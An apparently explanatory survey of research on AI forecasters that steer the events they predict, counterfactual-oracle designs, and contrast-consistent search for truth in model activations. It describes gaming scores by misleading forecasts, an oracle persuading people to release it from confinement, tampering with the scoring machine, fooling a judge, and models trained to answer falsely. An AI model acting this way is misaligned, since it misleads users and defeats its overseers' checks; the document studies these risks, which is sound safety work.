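*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers audits as another way to keep forecasters honest. In Chan's model, an event has an original probability before anyone reacts to the forecast. The further a forecaster's report is from that probability, the more likely the forecaster is to be caught in an audit and fined.

The pharmacy example fits a version of this model in which the original probability is 1/3 and moves 40% of the way towards the AI's report. Without audits, the best report is 0%. If the expected fine is half the squared gap between the report and the original probability, the best report rises to about 24%. With a fine ten times as large, it is about 32%. Chan proves that under a strictly proper scoring rule, no fine, however large, makes the best report equal the original probability, unless that probability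 is 0%, 50% or 100%.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee whatever happens. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering the outcome, and can only lose money by misreporting. But whoever designs the audit has to know something about the original probability, which is what the forecaster was supposed to provide. Chan acknowledges this, and adds that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

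The original probability may not even be accurate once it is reported. In Chan's other version of the model, confident forecasts make events less predictable, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory seems certain. If the candidate originally has a 90% chance, announcing 90% reduces it to about 64%. Chan's scheme would still reward a forecaster for reporting 90%.

### Conditional forecasts and rival forecasters

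Sometimes there is no accurate forecast to report. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In their simplified example, distancing always prevents the outbreak and doing nothing always allows it, so any single probability the forecaster reports will be wrong. The forecaster can avoid this problem with a conditional forecast, which predicts the outcome under each policy: many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions remain true whichever policy the government chooses.

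However, conditional forecasts give the forecaster a new way to steer decisions. Suppose a manager wants to pick the project most likely to succeed, and project A has a 50% chance while project B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the manager picks A and the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager picks B, and an honest forecast for B earns an average score of about 0.19, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. Nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false, because the manager never tries A.

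*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each one relative to the others. A forecaster that makes the outcome more predictable gains no advantage, because its rivals benefit as well. In the project example, suppose one forecaster understates A's chances and the other is honest. If the manager believes the more optimistic forecast for each project, A goes ahead and the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.09 on average. Hudson proves that under this scoring, honesty about the best option is in each forecaster's interest, assuming they all have the same information.

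Hudson also trained small models in a simulated world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. With ordinary scoring, the models learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Models trained with relative scoring didn't learn to steer, and relative scoring also reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

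The same idea works on the pharmacy question. If the AI publishes a forecast of 0%, its average penalty is 0.200, while a rival that privately forecast 1/3 has an average penalty of 0.178. This suggests that subtracting a group's average reward, as the training methods in the previous section do, could offer some accidental protection. If a developer published one forecast from each group and scored the whole group on the same outcome, a forecast that made the event more predictable would improve the other forecasts' scores too.

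Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the part of the score that comes from the event's unpredictability. This requires at least two outcomes that follow the same forecast. If an AI reported 0% to 100 similar pharmacies and 20 of them ran out, its estimated error would be 0.2² = 0.04, less a small correction for chance. An accurate forecast would score zero on average, however unpredictable the event was, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer a 10% chance of peace to a 50% one. But a peace negotiation happens only once, so the method can't be used there.

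### Training that settles on a fixed point

So far, the forecaster has looked for the report with the best score, taking its own influence into account. Training can instead treat each outcome as given and move the next forecast closer to it.

Suppose the AI begins by reporting a 0% chance of a shortage. Shortages then happen 20% of the time, so the developer retrains it to report 20%. Reporting 20% raises the rate to 28%, reporting 28% raises it to 31.2%, and the forecasts approach 1/3. At 1/3, retraining no longer changes the forecast, which researchers call performative stability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for strictly proper scoring rules, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

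Retraining doesn't always converge, and when it does, the result can be undesirable. In the bank example, it leads to the 10% forecast if the AI's first forecast is below 60%, and to the 90% forecast if it is above. The bank's survival therefore depends on an arbitrary starting point, even though the AI isn't choosing the more predictable result.

Whether a model learns to steer outcomes also depends on the training algorithm. Adjusting a forecast directly towards the observed outcome leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. Reinforcement learning, which tries out forecasts and reinforces those that earn the most reward, can instead find the forecast with the best score, even if steering the outcome contributes to that score. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that developers can also reintroduce steering by accident, for instance by choosing the training settings that give the best total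 score.

Heitzig thinks the main danger is that an AI could choose among several fixed points. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same concern about AI systems that only predict. Heitzig's example is a start-up whose chance of success could settle at 10%, 80% or 90%, depending on what the AI tells its founder and investors. Heitzig would have the AI report a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule, rather than pick one number itself. The set has to remain correct even if readers act on only part of it.

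The smallest such set always exists. In the start-up example, though, it includes 10% and leaves out 80% and 90%, because the chance of success with no forecast is 40% and repeated forecasts from there drift downwards. A version that includes all three fixed points gives a range from 10% to 90%, which removes the AI's choice but gives the founder very little information.

### Past questions had no readers

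Most of the forecasters in the previous section trained on past events, which their forecasts could not affect. Once people start using a model, its forecasts can affect the events it predicts.

A released model might forecast what would have happened if nobody had read its forecast, which would make it wrong about the election above. It might instead account for readers' reactions and report a fixed point, or look for whichever report would score best. All three could get identical scores on past questions, so those scores can't show which kind of model a developer has trained. Hudson lists this as one way steering could arise without anyone rewarding it. Oesterheld and colleagues are more hopeful that a model trained only on historical data might settle on fixed points, if its understanding of the world includes the effects of its own forecasts. The experiments in these papers use simulated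 forecasters and small models, so they don't establish what a large language model would do.

Developers can also reward steering after release, even if they never train on live questions. Suppose a company releases two versions of the pharmacy forecaster to different towns. One reports 1/3 and has an average Brier score of 0.222, and the other reports 0 and averages 0.200. Lower Brier scores are better, so if the company chooses by score, it will keep the second version, which misleads people.

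*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that rules this out. The model trains on a fixed dataset, and the developer can't use the results of its released forecasts to update it or to select its successors. The developer therefore has to give up choosing models by their record in real use, which would be an obvious way to find the best forecaster.

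## The counterfactual oracle

A model that trains only on a fixed dataset gains nothing by steering events, but it can't learn from new questions either. An older proposal lets a model learn from new questions, but only from answers that nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design the counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and this one is "counterfactual" because its answers describe a world in which nobody reads them.

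Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from confinement. If escaping brought the highest reward, an ordinary oracle would always give that answer. The design also covers milder influence, such as the misleading pharmacy forecast of 0% in the previous section.

### Erasing a few answers

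The procedure works as follows:

1. People ask about a quantity *F* that they will be able to measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*.
3. A random draw decides, with a small probability, whether to erase the answer. Erasing it means hiding it from everyone.
4. After an erasure, an automated system stores *o*, waits for the fact, and pays the oracle a reward *S*(*F*, *o*). *S* is a proper scoring rule, written here so that higher is better.
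5. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

To find the oracle's best answer, call the probability of erasure ε. The average reward for answering *o* is

ε × (average of *S*(*F*, *o*) when the answer is erased) + (1 − ε) × 0

The factor ε shrinks the reward for every answer equally, so it doesn't change which answer is best. All that matters is the average score after an erasure. Nobody reads *o* in those episodes, so *o* can't affect *F*, and *F* has the same expected value whatever the oracle answers. Write that value as E(*F* | erasure). If the score is the squared error with a minus sign, its average is

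−(*o* − E(*F* | erasure))² − (variance of *F* after an erasure)

The oracle can change only the first term, which is best when *o* = E(*F* | erasure). The second term is the event's unpredictability, which the forecasters in the previous section could reduce by steering events but this oracle cannot.

Suppose a pharmacy has a 20% chance of a shortage when customers hear no forecast. After an erasure, the average penalty for reporting *p* is (*p* − 0.2)² + 0.16, so the best report is 20%. Under ordinary scoring, the best report was 0%. When people read the 20% forecast, some stock up and the chance rises to 28%. The forecast is then eight percentage points too low, but the error doesn't improve the oracle's score.

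The reward for answers that people read doesn't have to be zero. Any fixed amount would do, provided the oracle can't influence the draw. If that reward is zero and erased answers receive a squared-error penalty, an oracle that could influence the draw would do best to avoid erasure, since only erased answers are penalized.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also let the oracle choose what to forecast. It names the most likely outcome and gives a probability *o* that this is right. The simplest version uses the reward that Chandak and colleagues first tried for OpenForesight, so an oracle trained on it could also learn to answer "Unknown" often.

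### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on the profits of 26 made-up companies. If nobody sees a forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the public sees a company's forecast, that company earns 70% of its original amount plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input was the company's identity, and it learned only from erased episodes.

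For a company that would earn 6 with no forecast, the best answer is 6. Once the public reads that forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. To stay accurate after publication, a forecast *f* would have to satisfy *f* = 4.2 + 0.6*f*, which gives *f* = 10.5.

The network's error fell to zero on erased episodes but not on the ones people read. Once the network has learned what each company would earn if nobody read the forecast, a published forecast is too low by 30% of that profit, so the squared error is 0.09 times the profit squared. The squared profits average 212.5 over the 26 companies, so if people ask about each company equally often, the mean squared error levels off near 19.1. A typical miss is then about 4.4, compared with an average profit of 12.5 when nobody reads the forecasts.

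The experiment shows the design's drawback more clearly than its benefit. In this market, a network trained on published forecasts would have settled on the self-consistent ones, such as 10.5, and its error would also have gone to zero. Each company has only one such forecast, and it is exactly right, so an ordinary forecaster would not have scored better by misleading anyone. A harder test would use something like the bank run in the previous section, where announcing certain ruin earned the best score.

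No one appears to have published a trial of erasure with a language model. FutureWorld, the forecasting system that trains on each day's new questions, stores every forecast until the outcome is known. If nobody acts on the forecasts before then, all its episodes are in effect erased. A real trial would publish most of the forecasts, hide a random sample, and compare a model trained on the hidden forecasts with one trained on the published forecasts.

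### Cutting the path from answer to reward

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) analyses the design using diagrams in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first influences the second. A system can increase its reward by changing the world only if one arrow runs from its answer to the world and another from the world to its reward.

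| Situation | Answer → world | World → reward | Answer → reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question-answering system | yes | yes | yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, people read the answer | yes | no | no |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | no | yes | yes |

The oracle's reward depends on the world only after an erasure, when the oracle has no way to influence the world. When people read the answer, the oracle can influence the world, but its reward is fixed.

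*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows both cases in one diagram with two copies of the world. In the actual world, people read the answer and it changes what happens, but no arrow leads from that world to the reward. The reward depends on how well the answer matches what happens in the second copy, where nobody reads it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds the second copy into the oracle's planning. The oracle models a world in which people always see a blank screen, whatever it answers. It works out which answer would score best in that world and then displays that answer on a real screen, so people can read every answer.

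The oracle has to predict what people do after seeing a blank screen, but its records contain no such cases. Holtman suggests using records of times when the oracle answered a different question, since those answers revealed nothing about the present one. Alternatively, developers can erase a few real answers, as in the original design. Real erasures also let developers check the predictions. Without them, the oracle could be wrong about how people behave when they have no forecast, and its published answers would not show it.

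*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a similar approach for models trained to predict data. The user asks the model about a world where a random number generator has produced the number that means "ignore the predictor's output". If the numbers are truly random, even a deceptive model can't manipulate them.

### Training on a random sample of live questions

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, describes the design in more familiar terms in the post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In supervised learning, a program compares a model's answer with a correct label, and training reduces the difference. Dai's version adds some conditions:

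- during a training episode, only the program that compares the answer with the label sees the answer;
- the label comes from a process that the answer can't affect;
- the model keeps learning while people use it, so it can adjust as the world changes;
- a random draw chooses which episodes to train on.

An erasure then just means that the episode was drawn for training. The developer can skip training on all other episodes, so the zero reward is unnecessary.

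Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already described the same kind of sampling in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually collect training data before releasing a model, so the questions people later ask may differ from the ones it trained on. Under Christiano's procedure, any question users ask can be chosen for training, but only after the model has answered it. If the model can't predict which questions will be chosen, it can't treat them differently from the others, so good behaviour on the training questions implies good behaviour on the rest. Christiano considers this more protection than most systems need.

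The procedure addresses Hudson's worry that a model trained on past events might start to steer outcomes after release. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes point out that erased questions, unlike historical ones, are live questions whose answers would normally have influenced events. Training on them therefore covers the situation in which a model might begin to steer.

Christiano's guarantee is about how the model answers, and it doesn't make the published answers accurate. In the company experiment, the network forecasts 6 whether or not people will read the forecast, which is right if nobody reads it and wrong if people do.

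The guarantee also holds on average, so people can still receive rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000 and developers erase 1% of its answers. A million questions would produce about 100 dangerous answers. Developers would erase about one of these and use it in training, and people would read the other 99.

Erasure also produces few lessons, and each one leaves someone without an answer. At a rate of 1%, 50,000 questions yield only 500 lessons. Turtel and colleagues trained their first forecaster on 5,120 questions, and collecting that many lessons through 1% erasure would take 512,000 live questions. Raising the rate to 10% would reduce this to 51,200, but would hide one answer in ten. Each lesson also becomes available only after its event resolves.

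Armstrong and O'Rourke let the oracle answer many questions in one episode and add up the scores if an erasure happens. This doesn't reduce the share of answers that people lose, because an erasure hides every answer in the episode. Training first on past events would help more, since the erasures would only have to correct an already good forecaster. Bengio and colleagues avoid losing answers by doing without live feedback. They would let a later training run use what happened after release, but only as ordinary observations in a larger dataset.

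### Questions worth asking

A forecast that assumes nobody will read it is often the most useful kind of warning. Holtman notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because people act on them. If a city asks how much damage a flood will do, an estimate of the damage without any warning shows how much the city could save by acting.

For other questions, assuming that nobody reads the answer is a drawback. Heitzig objects that the assumption is false once people have read the answer, so the answer describes the wrong world. An investor who reads a profit forecast of 6 wants to know that the company will actually earn 7.8. The objection matters less when readers have little influence on the outcome.

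The oracle's answer can also be no better than the measurement that follows an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment whenever an erasure happens, because otherwise there is no result to score the answer against.

Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions in a 2019 *Contest*, and gave the example of choosing which of a million research projects to fund. The funder promises that, if the answer is erased, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare their results. The oracle then names the team it expects to beat a random rival most consistently. If the answer is erased, the funder must fund two teams it didn't choose on merit.

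Questions with long answers carry another risk. One entrant proposed that, after an erasure, people should wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would try to predict that message. The entrant warned that if a hostile AI arose in the world where the answer was erased, it could write the message itself, and an accurate oracle would pass it on. The danger is greatest if people link several oracles together to get messages from further in the future. Better scoring would not help, because the harmful message would be the correct prediction.

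### How readers can still influence the score

The design depends on the answer having no effect after an erasure. People can easily break this condition by asking the question again, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid it. In the company example, if the public reads a second oracle's forecast of 6 after the first oracle's answer is erased, the company earns 7.8, so 7.8 would have been the first oracle's best answer. If people keep asking until they get an answer, the best forecast for every oracle in the chain is 10.5, the self-fulfilling one.

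Rewording the question has the same effect. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to do this, because they will want answers to all their questions. They add that the answer to one question can reveal the answer to another. A pharmacy that loses its forecast of a shortage could ask how many packs will be left on Friday instead. An exchange in the *Contest* comments suggests a stricter rule, that after an erasure nobody uses an oracle until the erased question has resolved. Because erasures are rare, the operator could buy "erasure insurance" and use the payout to compensate customers for the wait.

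The problem can also arise when two organisations each ask only once. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. When one oracle's answer is erased, the public can still read the other's.

For the company that would earn 6, each oracle does best by forecasting 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast. This assumes that the public reacts to one forecast the same way as to two matching ones, and it ignores the rare cases in which both answers are erased. The only stable result is for both oracles to forecast 10.5. Neither accounts for its own influence, but together they arrive at the forecast that publication makes true. If several forecasts would come true once published, as in the bank run, the oracles could settle on a harmful one.

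A comment on Dai's post suggests fixing this by having all the oracles use the same random number generator. Both answers would then disappear together, and both oracles would forecast 6. But rival companies would have to cooperate. They would also have to agree on what counts as an oracle, because financial analysts and ordinary forecasting software also publish predictions that move prices.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends asking about a world that contains no other predictive AI, or one where people ignore all of it. Rubi and Johannes reach a similar conclusion, but note that nobody knows how to train an oracle for such a world. Developers can hide one oracle's answer and see what happens, but they can't remove every oracle from the world to see what would happen.

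### Caring about later questions

The design also requires the oracle to be myopic, meaning it tries to do well only on the current question. Rubi and Johannes describe how an oracle that maximised its total accuracy over all future questions would benefit from a rapid stream of easy ones, while one that minimised its total error would benefit from people asking fewer questions. Either could use its answers to influence people towards the outcome that benefits it, since people read 99% of the answers when 1% are erased.

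The random draw gives some protection, because the oracle has no information about which answers people will read. If it distorts its forecasts to influence readers, it also distorts the erased ones, which lowers its score. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, adjusts a model to reduce its error on the current question, so it should remove this distortion.

Other training methods may favour models whose behaviour on one question helps them succeed on later ones. A comment on Dai's post describes a hypothetical algorithm that scrambles a model's weights whenever the model fails at a question and leaves them unchanged whenever it succeeds. After a long time, the surviving model is likely to be one whose behaviour also leads to success on future questions. Comparing many models over many questions and keeping the best has a similar effect.

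Erasure also can't penalise an oracle for influencing readers in ways that don't make its answers less accurate. If two wordings of an answer would get the same score, an oracle could choose between them according to their effect on readers. It has far more room to do this in a long report than in a single number. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the choice by making the oracle pick from a short list of safe answers. But people always read its answer, so it can still make self-fulfilling forecasts.

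Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that ordinary training produces myopic oracles by default, but they know of no way to guarantee or test this. They also warn that myopia may not be enough, because an oracle might treat its own choice as evidence of what its copies will choose. It might then give up some accuracy now if doing so suggested that the copies would make its own question easier.

### Tampering with the score

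Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the discussion of Dai's post. The oracle's answer passes through the physical machine that computes the score, so an oracle that found a flaw in the machine might be able to get a perfect score with a wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues mention a real flaw of this kind, in which the right sequence of moves makes a Super Mario game run arbitrary code. Tampering would be especially hard to notice here because nobody looks at the erased answers.

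Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller if the machine only stores the answer and measures its distance from an independently produced label. This argument is persuasive for numerical forecasts, since there are few ways to exploit a program that subtracts one number from another. It is weaker for long answers, because comparing them with the label may require a language model. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment showed that a model can learn to fool such a judge.

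Armstrong and O'Rourke call the counterfactual oracle safe, but Dai still considers that description wrong or misleading. A hostile government or AI could take control of the source of the labels, and the oracle would then learn to predict whatever that source would record. Training might also produce a model with a different objective from the intended one. A later section covers the dispute over this risk.

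### When the fact is a reviewer's verdict

Erasure removes the reward for persuading readers, but whether the oracle then aims at truth depends on what the automated system records. An oracle scored against a measured temperature does best by reporting the reading it expects, while one scored against a reviewer's verdict does best by predicting the reviewer's approval.

Suppose that each time the oracle's answer is erased, the grader with 80 errors from the first section answers the question without having seen it, and the oracle scores a point if the two answers match. Erasure prevents the oracle from persuading the grader to make new mistakes, which the models did in Wen and colleagues' study. But the oracle still scores higher if it reproduces the grader's 80 existing errors than if it answers those questions truthfully.

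Christiano's *human in the counterfactual loop* proposes such a system as a form of supervision that takes little human time. Whenever an autonomous system needs feedback on a decision, such as whether to buy an asset, it consults a person at random, with a probability of perhaps 0.001%. Every time, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and uses that prediction when deciding. At this rate, 50,000 decisions would usually pass without any consultation, so the system would have to learn about the person mainly from other information.

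Although the prediction can't sway the reviewer, who may never see it, the proposed decision still can, because the reviewer has to judge it from the information the system provides. A system that looked for proposals with high predicted approval could find some that merely sound good. Christiano defends the approach by arguing that the reviewer can spend far longer on a rare consultation than on a routine one, and that a whole group could do the reviewing. This should make the verdict better informed. Christiano states the target openly in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which describes the learner as "trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly".

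Several entries in Armstrong's *Contest* also had the oracle predict human judgments. One asked it to predict the highest-voted future posts on an AI safety forum. Popular posts may well be good, but an oracle trained this way would reproduce any mistake that the voters liked.

In his entry, Evan Hubinger tried to improve the human answer. After an erasure, a person answers the question with help from the oracle on smaller questions, and the oracle's reward depends on how closely its hidden answer matches the person's. This help lets the person answer harder questions than they could alone. But because the person reads the oracle's answers to the smaller questions while answering the main one, Dai worried that the oracle might choose those answers to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Another participant replied that an oracle concerned only with its current question would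 have no reason to do this.

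## Contrast-consistent search for truth inside a model

A counterfactual oracle learns only if something records the right answer after an erasure. For some questions, no measurement will ever provide that record, and the people judging the answer could all make the same mistake. In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no recorded answers. They reasoned that a model trained on huge amounts of text has probably learned a good deal about which statements are true, even if its training rewards it for writing something else. CCS looks for this knowledge in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads. It was an early example of unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it knows without giving it correct labels.

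CCS applies a probe to the model's activations. The probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Fitting the probe means choosing these weights, and it doesn't change the language model.

### Fitting a probe without labels

CCS first turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both texts, and the probe gives each a probability of being true. Call these *p*⁺ for the "yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "no" text. Exactly one of the two texts is true, so a probe that tracks truth should give probabilities that add up to 1. The weights are chosen to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

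loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]²

The first term penalizes inconsistency. A useless probe that assigns 50% to everything would satisfy that term, so the second term penalizes a lack of confidence.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
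| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the first row this gives 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

The last two rows have the same loss, so a probe that gets every question right scores no better than one that gets every question wrong. Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy with its answers as given and with them flipped, then kept the higher result, which requires labels. They also outline a way to choose between the two versions without labels, using statements joined by "and".

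An even easier way to get a loss of zero is to check whether the text ends in "Yes". To prevent this, CCS normalizes the activations before fitting the probe, subtracting the average activation for "yes" texts from each "yes" text's activation and doing the same for "no" texts. Suppose one activation is 5 for texts ending in "Yes" and −5 for texts ending in "No", plus 1 if the text is true and minus 1 if it is false. True "yes" texts then have a value of 6 and false ones 4, while true "no" texts have a value of −4 and false ones −6. If half the texts of each kind are true, the averages are 5 and −5. Subtracting them leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one.

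### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models from 2019–2021 on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Their averages exclude one model whose training data included nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for any general preference for one answer. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the question, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across wordings, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers. A similar probe fitted with correct labels was right 83.7% of the time.

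The gain varied a lot between models. CCS was almost 13 points more accurate than T5's own answers but 2 points less accurate than RoBERTa's. Probes fitted on one dataset usually worked on the others too, which suggests they detected something more general than a quirk of one task.

One experiment tried to separate the knowledge inside a model from the text it writes. The researchers began each prompt with wrongly answered questions, hoping that the model would imitate the errors. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed at about 83%. But the models behaved much the same when the answers in the prompt were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. None of the tests involved a model trying to deceive anyone.

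It is also unclear how much the consistency loss contributed. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method that does not use consistency. It takes the difference between the two sets of activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. This method was still right 70.1% of the time.

### Any yes-or-no property fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions is consistent in this way. This contradicts the case for CCS, which rested on the idea that few features other than truth would be consistent.

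The proof is short. Pick any property, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and take a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two terms of the loss are then

- consistency: [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0;
- confidence: [the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*]² = 0, because one of them is always 0.

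The loss can't be negative, so this probe has the lowest possible loss. It outputs *h* for every question, so its output shows whether the number of letters is even and nothing about cats.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Swapping the probabilities that a probe gives to "true" and "false" on any set of questions does not change its loss. For example, if a probe gives the two answers to a question probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of being true, the swap changes these to 0.1 and 0.8. To prove the theorem, Farquhar and colleagues first had to correct a slight bias in the original loss towards low probabilities. With the corrected formula, both pairs have a loss of 0.02.

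The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. In practice, a CCS probe is a weighted sum of activations, so it can only detect properties of the text that the model encodes linearly. Among those, it tends to find one that the model represents strongly, called a salient feature. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) similarly notes that a probe fitted with labels needs the model to represent the right feature, while an unsupervised probe needs that feature to be the most salient.

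A labeler's belief is also a yes-or-no property. A labeler who thinks the answer to a question is "yes" will accept the "yes" text and reject the "no" text, so a probe that reports the labeler's beliefs can have a loss of zero. A probe that tracks the truth can too. For the grader in the first section, which made 80 errors, the probe that tracks the grader's beliefs would match the grader's labels better than the one that tracks the truth.

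Representing such beliefs helps a language model predict what people write. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people. They report that Burns has suggested there may be few enough truth-like features to list them all and identify the model's own knowledge, but they think there will be too many.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues also tested which features CCS finds in practice. They used three models, the largest being Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. In each test, they fitted 50 probes from different random starting points.

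In the first test, the probes had to tell whether a film review was positive. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy about the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many had learned to separate the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

In the second test, the researchers added a randomly chosen opinion of the review to the prompt and attributed it to Alice, an expert whom everyone copies. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With one model, which had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

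In the third test, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company, but it never stated her answer to the current question. Almost half the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave her wrong answer for company texts, while still classifying other topics well. The simpler methods did better, as did CCS on the instruction-tuned model.

These experiments show that CCS can miss the truth even when the model represents it, since probes fitted with labels still found it. They are weaker evidence that CCS picks up beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the second test, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. But the failure was easy to see because Alice's opinions were random, whereas a probe that had picked up the beliefs of a labeler who is right 92% of the time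 would seem to work very well.

### Removing the distraction

"Banana" can mislead CCS even though the word appears in both halves of a contrast pair. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains that models also represent combinations of features. Suppose an activation is 1 when "positive" appears with "Banana" or "negative" appears with "Shed", and −1 otherwise. Half of the "positive" texts have a 1 and half have a −1, so the average is 0 and the usual normalization changes nothing. A probe that reads this activation will output "positive" for every banana prompt and "negative" for every shed prompt, with complete consistency.

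Their fix, cluster normalization, sorts the pairs into groups with similar activations and normalizes each group separately. Within the banana group, every "positive" text has a value of 1, so subtracting the group's average leaves 0 and removes the distraction. The difference between true and false texts remains because the group contains both positive and negative reviews. The method sorts pairs by their average activations to avoid grouping them by truth, since each average combines a true text with a false one.

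| Test on Mistral-7B | CCS | CCS with cluster normalization | Probe fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues found that distractions had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, most of the Laurito team's CCS probes on Mistral-7B no longer tracked the review's sentiment, but only a few tracked Alice's opinion instead.

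Both teams also found a subtler problem, which is that CCS gives different answers depending on whose knowledge the prompt seems to call for. On a set of claims that includes common misconceptions, Laurito and colleagues measured an accuracy of 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one that introduced a careful Professor Smith. Cluster normalization left these figures almost unchanged, because the probe was picking up the professor's supposed knowledge itself rather than a distracting feature that could be removed.

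A labeler's beliefs would probably be just as hard to remove. Cluster normalization assumes that a pair's average activations contain no information about the right answer. If those averages encoded the answer that a usually correct labeler would give, they would contain a lot of that information, and normalizing each group would remove much of the truth along with the labeler's errors.

### Models with two sets of answers

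Inserted words and opinions are artificial. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a case closer to the real concern, where a model represents the truth internally but has learned to write something else. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They used twelve such tasks and eight base models to produce 96 "quirky" models.

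In the hardest test, the researchers fitted a probe on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tried it on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and a score near 0 means the probe has true and false reversed. They then calculated how far each probe closed the gap between a probe trained to give Bob's answers, which scored 0.53, and one trained to give the right answers in Alice's prompts, which scored 0.87.

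The best probe, which used correct labels, closed 75% of this gap, and 89% on questions of all difficulties. CCS closed 54% when fitted on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted on all the questions, including Bob's. This is a serious weakness because the main attraction of an unsupervised method is that it can use questions nobody has labeled. Varying the wording of the prompts also cut CCS's recovery on Mistral-7B from 67% of the gap to nothing, although ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness restored most of it.

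One advantage of CCS was that it rarely learned to predict what the model would write. Some probes fitted with labels did, especially in the later layers of the network, and so gave Bob's answers when Bob was in the prompt. CCS usually either found the truth or did poorly on Alice's questions too, where the failure is easier to notice.

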